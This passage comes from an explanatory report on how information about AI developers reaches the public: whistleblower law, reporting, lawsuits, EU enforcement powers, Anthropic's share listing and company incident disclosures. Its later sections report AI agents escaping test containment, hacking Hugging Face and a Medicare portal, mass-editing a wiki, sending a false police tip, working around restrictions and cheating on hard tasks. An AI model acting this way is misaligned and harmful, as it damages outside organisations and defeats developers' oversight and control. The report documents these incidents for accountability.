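California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of these models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no other law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or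 colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same evidence has to rely on older, general laws. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Even these protections might not last, because a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Whether they survive would depend on the bill's final wording.

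A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover reports of lawbreaking or serious dangers to the public, whether made to the government, to Congress or inside the company, and employers could not make staff waive its protection by contract. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to broaden the proposals before it.

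The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, goes further in one respect, because it can protect someone who goes to the press. The person must normally have reported the breach to the authorities first and received no adequate response, unless the public is in imminent danger or reporting to the authorities would be pointless or risky. The directive covers breaches of the law, so it may not cover a danger that breaks no rule. It is also unlikely to help an engineer in San Francisco whose employer and contract are American.

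In the United States, a confidentiality agreement can't stop an employee from reporting a crime to the government, but it can generally stop them from showing a reporter the company's test results, code or plans. OpenAI's 2024 policy change did not affect this, because it concerned criticism rather than secrets. A former employee may now call the company reckless in public, but may still have to withhold the document that led them to think so. Quartz reported, however, that OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement agreement was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them.

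### The facts that reporters rarely get

| Investigation | What reporters had | What the company conceded | What could settle the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox, May 2024 | Exit agreements and signed company papers | The terms existed, and it dropped them | Executives' messages about the terms |
| Fortune, May 2024 | Six unnamed people and a public promise | Nothing, as it did not reply | Records of who got how much computing power |
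| Reuters, August 2025 | The chatbot rules | The document was authentic, and it removed passages | Reviewers' comments and chat logs |
| New York Times, September 2026 | Staff emails and the executives' reply | It needed to improve its safety practices faster | Monitoring records from the tests |
| Reuters, November 2026 | Five unnamed people | It had restricted access to sensitive work | Logs showing who opened sensitive files |

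Journalists covering AI developers have learned a good deal about contracts, broken or doubtful promises and disputes among leaders. They have rarely obtained the technical evidence: full test results, incident logs or a company's own estimate of how likely its models are to cause serious harm. This is almost the reverse of the Exxon reporting, in which ICN and the Columbia team could describe the company's science in detail but not how its executives had argued about it.

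This is partly because dozens of people hear about a quarrel between executives, and anyone on a team can notice that it isn't getting the chips it was promised. Those facts are also easy to explain to a reporter over the phone. A test result means little to someone who doesn't know how the test worked or what an ordinary score would be, and a reporter who received only the worst ten pages of a long report could easily misjudge it. Exxon's defenders complained that the reporting left out caveats, and that complaint would be harder to answer about a test that outsiders can't repeat.

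Most of the people who could explain the results properly work on small safety and security teams. If a newspaper published an incident log, the company might have only a few people to suspect, and it could check which of them had opened the file.

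## What lawsuits, regulators and the companies themselves have disclosed about AI developers

Judges and regulators can demand the test results and logs that reporters rarely get. But a plaintiff can demand only documents relevant to the claim, and most of the lawsuits that have produced documents about AI developers concerned money or copyright. Those documents have revealed a lot about the founders' quarrels and the companies' training data, but much less about how dangerous anyone thought the models were.

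### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in early 2024. He had given it about $38 million when it was a charity, and he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of turning it into a business to enrich themselves. He refiled the suit in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

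OpenAI and Musk both made founders' emails public long before the trial. OpenAI posted several on its website within days of the first complaint, and Musk's lawyers filed more that November. Each side chose emails that helped it, so neither set is a fair sample. But two opponents choosing from the same correspondence probably leave out less than one would alone.

One of these emails resembles the Exxon papers. In December 2015 OpenAI announced it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Less than a month later Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote privately to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange eight years later to show that Musk had agreed, but it also showed that the founders expected to be less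 open than their announcement suggested.

Discovery then produced evidence that a reporter would be unlikely to get. Brockman had to hand over a private diary, and parts of it became public in January 2026. In 2017 he had written in it that turning OpenAI into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI accused Musk of quoting the diary selectively and published longer extracts.

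Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and the transcript became public about a month later. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The directors briefly removed Altman in November 2023.

Much of this was already known. In March 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey had described the memo in the Wall Street Journal and reported that much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief. Hagey also reported that Altman had told colleagues the company's lawyers had excused a new model from a safety review, but that when they checked, the lawyer in charge did not know where Altman had got that idea.

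The deposition added Sutskever's confirmation and an account of brief talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. It also weakened the memo, because Sutskever conceded under questioning that he had relied heavily on Murati and had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. A reporter with a leaked copy of the memo might never have learned about these weaknesses.

The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and had three years to sue, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

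After more than two years of litigation, nobody has ruled on whether the founders broke their promises. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not reach the question of whether Microsoft had helped them. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal. Fortune reported that the judge expected him to struggle, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

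The documents and testimony used in court remain public even though Musk lost. Papers that the parties exchanged but never filed are presumably still secret. They might not contain much about safety, since neither side in a dispute about a charity's money had much reason to ask for test results.

### The pirated books

Authors who sued Meta and Anthropic over their books obtained evidence of executives making a decision. The Exxon reporters had looked for this kind of evidence and not found it.

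Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta in July 2023 for training its language models on their books without permission. Meta asked the court to keep parts of the evidence secret. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was designed "to avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect business information.

The evidence included messages about LibGen, an online library of pirated books. In 2023 one engineer wrote that "torrenting [downloading files from other users] from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". According to an internal memo, the team got approval to use LibGen after someone took the question to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

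The plaintiffs lost the main part of their case anyway. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on their books was fair use, largely because they had not shown that it harmed the market for the books. He left open a narrower claim that Meta had passed pirated copies to other people while downloading them.

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the company could lawfully train on books and scan printed books it had bought, but that downloading more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library was not fair use. His ruling quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the "legal/practice/business slog" that piracy had let the company avoid. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

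After the settlement, a judge unsealed part of the evidence, which often stays out of public view when a case settles. The Washington Post reported in January 2026 on "Project Panama", in which Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their spines and scanned the pages. An internal planning document from about two years earlier included the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Project Panama was the part of Anthropic's book collecting that Alsup had found lawful.

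The cases show that managers at both companies took legal risks to get training data, but neither case was about safety. They are weak evidence that those managers would take similar risks with dangerous models, because an executive can think copyright law is wrong or unclear and still be careful about a model that might help someone make a weapon.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The lawsuits by families who blame a chatbot for a relative's death are mainly about safety. But so far, the best-known cases have made public more of the users' records than of the companies' records.

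In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so Garcia's lawyers never showed a jury the companies' files.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and could quote them without discovery. Their lawyers relied on public information to describe OpenAI's conduct, as Exxon's opponents had to describe Exxon's. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and The Washington Post had reported something very similar in July 2024. The lawyers also compared published versions of OpenAI's rules for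 its models and alleged that the company had loosened its rules on self-harm.

OpenAI replied that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't judge whether the missing context changes much. Discovery can also be painful for the people who sue. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial.

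A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general against Meta over harm to children has produced better evidence about what a company knew. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal emails that the state had filed in the case. Meta's child safety staff had objected in early 2024 to chatbots that could have romantic conversations with minors. Other messages indicated that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking.

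Five months earlier, Reuters had published leaked chatbot rules that showed what Meta allowed. The emails show that staff had warned against some of it, and they link the decision more closely to the chief executive. They took about two years to become public, and the state chose which passages to file, as Massachusetts did in the Exxon case.

Some of the material courts order companies to hand over goes only to the opposing side in the lawsuit. In October 2026, a judge gave Apple access to testimony by OpenAI employees and some related documents in a trade-secret lawsuit, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026). Apple's lawyers may learn a good deal about how OpenAI works without the public learning any of it.

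### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, under the EU's AI Act without suing them first. *Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they are obeying the law.

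A company that refuses or misleads the Commission can be fined for that alone, up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that being based in the United States does not protect a company.

The Commission can also examine the models themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, with at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it can make the developer switch off its logging so that the company can't see what the inspectors tried.

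No reporter has powers like these, and few plaintiffs could get a judge to grant them. The Commission had to rely on persuasion until August. Officials spent months asking Anthropic for its Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June.

The first test of the new powers concerns incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic's Claude similarly breached three organisations. Commission officials were already talking to both companies by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies handed over some documents voluntarily.

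Constantin (2026), summarising a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the Commission's AI Office found those documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether developers test models in environments the models cannot break out of.

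Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from such tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The same problem could arise with Google, which disclosed in September that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems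 during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were questioning the extent of the EU's powers.

### What the Commission may keep secret

Even if the Commission gets everything it asks for, the public may see little of it. Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the AI Act's confidentiality rule, which requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, and to delete the data it collects once it no longer needs them. Some of the Commission's evidence about AI models may therefore be gone in ten years, whereas New York still holds Exxon files that a later court or reporter might open.

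The rules for formal proceedings are similar. The Commission generally may not release documents containing business secrets. An accused company's outside lawyers and experts can see the full file, but may use it only in cases about the AI Act. The Commission says all members of the EU's scientific panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, have signed confidentiality declarations. The AI Office also keeps whistleblowers' reports confidential.

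Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticized this arrangement a year before enforcement began, arguing that a company can often block disclosure merely by claiming secrecy, while officials have to show that they strictly need the information.

Under procedural rules adopted in July 2026, the Commission can make a company justify its secrecy claims document by document, and can treat the documents as non-confidential if the company doesn't (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). It can also publish confidential information when there is an overriding interest in publication, after giving the company a week to object. But the rules don't require it to publish, and a regulator that expects to need a company's cooperation again may prefer not to.

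The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years unless someone goes to court.

### Anthropic's stock listing

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising about $81 billion at $83 a share, according to the Associated Press. Investors can now sue if they lose money because the company misled them about something important to its business. Meta and Google's parent company have faced this risk for years.

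The easiest claims to prove concern the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares. An investor who bought shares from the offering and sues the company over a false statement in that document does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, but does have to have lost money. Fortune reported that the shares stood about 45% above the offering price on 4 December, which is roughly $120, so for now the first buyers have almost no losses to sue over.

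Investors can also sue over later statements, such as a blog post claiming that a model is safe. They must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and must describe specific facts that strongly suggest this. Federal law generally freezes discovery until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss, so investors would need a leak, a news report or the company's own admission before they could obtain any internal test results.

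Delaware law may offer them a quicker route. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and the state lets shareholders inspect some company records before suing if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. In 2025 the state narrowed this right mainly to formal records, such as board minutes and papers prepared for directors. These reveal less than emails, but they include minutes, which nobody found for the Exxon board meeting where Levine spoke in 1989. The company can require the shareholder to keep the records confidential.

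A listed company must also report regularly to investors, and must disclose a significant cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that the attack is significant. That rule would largely not apply to a model that breaks into someone else's systems.

Investor lawsuits are unlikely to reveal much if the company has already warned investors about the danger. New York lost its case against Exxon partly because the company had disclosed that it used two different carbon figures. AI developers openly warn of catastrophic risks, so a plaintiff would need something more specific, such as a safeguard the company described to investors but did not have. The threat of lawsuits could also make executives more careful about what they publish, so they might make fewer false claims or just disclose less.

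### What the companies report themselves

AI developers have published more about their own failures than these lawsuits have revealed. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained in some detail how their agents got out, and these explanations are close to the technical evidence that reporters rarely get. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies largely blamed small operational mistakes that left the models online, and tasks so difficult that the models tried to cheat.

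But the reports depend on what the company notices, and OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face publicly disclosed on 16 July that unknown AI agents had attacked it. One of OpenAI's security engineers said in a talk that staff realised only then that their models had broken out for a second time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

OpenAI published its technical findings on 26 August, alongside reports by two independent research firms, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The firms' involvement makes the findings only somewhat more credible. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and given the auditors data from only one week. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI for something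 more useful, a public record of the agents' actions that any researcher could study, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

In early September independent researchers documented another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had been using a German coding wiki since mid-May and had made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The company also conceded that standards for such disclosures were overdue. Days later Fortune reported new data showing that the agents had reached a dozen more websites.

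That explanation has some merit, since a company that published every similar event would bury the important ones. But someone who reads only the chosen examples can't tell whether this kind of event happened twice or two hundred times.

The breach of an Australian government site shows how much the timing of disclosure depends on the company. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

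For about three months, the owner of a hacked health portal did not know who had been inside it. If the agent had done serious damage, officials would have missed the best time to limit it. A reporter would have struggled to find the story without help from somebody at OpenAI or a record left on the portal.

Anthropic has had similar delays. On 9 October it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

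In one of these cases, in July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had filed it as spam, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic deserves some credit for finding the case, since the police apparently didn't know an AI had written the tip, and probably nobody would have known without the company's report.

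No one can be sure how complete these reports are, either. METR, which keeps the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, warns that much worse incidents may exist that companies "didn't report to us or to the public, or which they didn't catch".

American law requires little disclosure of such incidents. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting them, but Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the country's transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a model that escapes its developer's control generally counts only if someone dies or is injured. The individual reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, and the state publishes only anonymous summaries.

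### Eight disclosures compared

The delays below run from the event to the first public account, except for the Medicare breach, where the date is when the Australian government found out.

| Disclosure | Route | Kind of fact | Delay | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's memo about Altman | A journalist, then a deposition | Dispute among leaders | About 17 months; two years for the sworn account | Partly, as Sutskever answered questions under oath |
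| Meta's use of pirated books | Copyright lawsuit | Source of training data, and who approved it | About two years | Yes, from messages in the court file |
| Meta staff's objections to romantic chatbots | State lawsuit | Safety warnings and the executive response | About two years | Partly, from passages the state chose |
| Adam Raine's conversations | Family's lawsuit | What a chatbot told a user | Four months | Partly, as the transcripts OpenAI filed are under seal |
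| Attack on Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI | Model behaviour and failed containment | Days; about six weeks for the technical report | Partly, as auditors reportedly saw one week of data |
| Edits to the German wiki | Independent researchers | Model behaviour | Nearly four months | Yes, from edits on a public site |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | OpenAI | Model behaviour | About three months | Probably only by the Australian government |
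| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Model behaviour | Two to three months | The police could confirm that they had received it |
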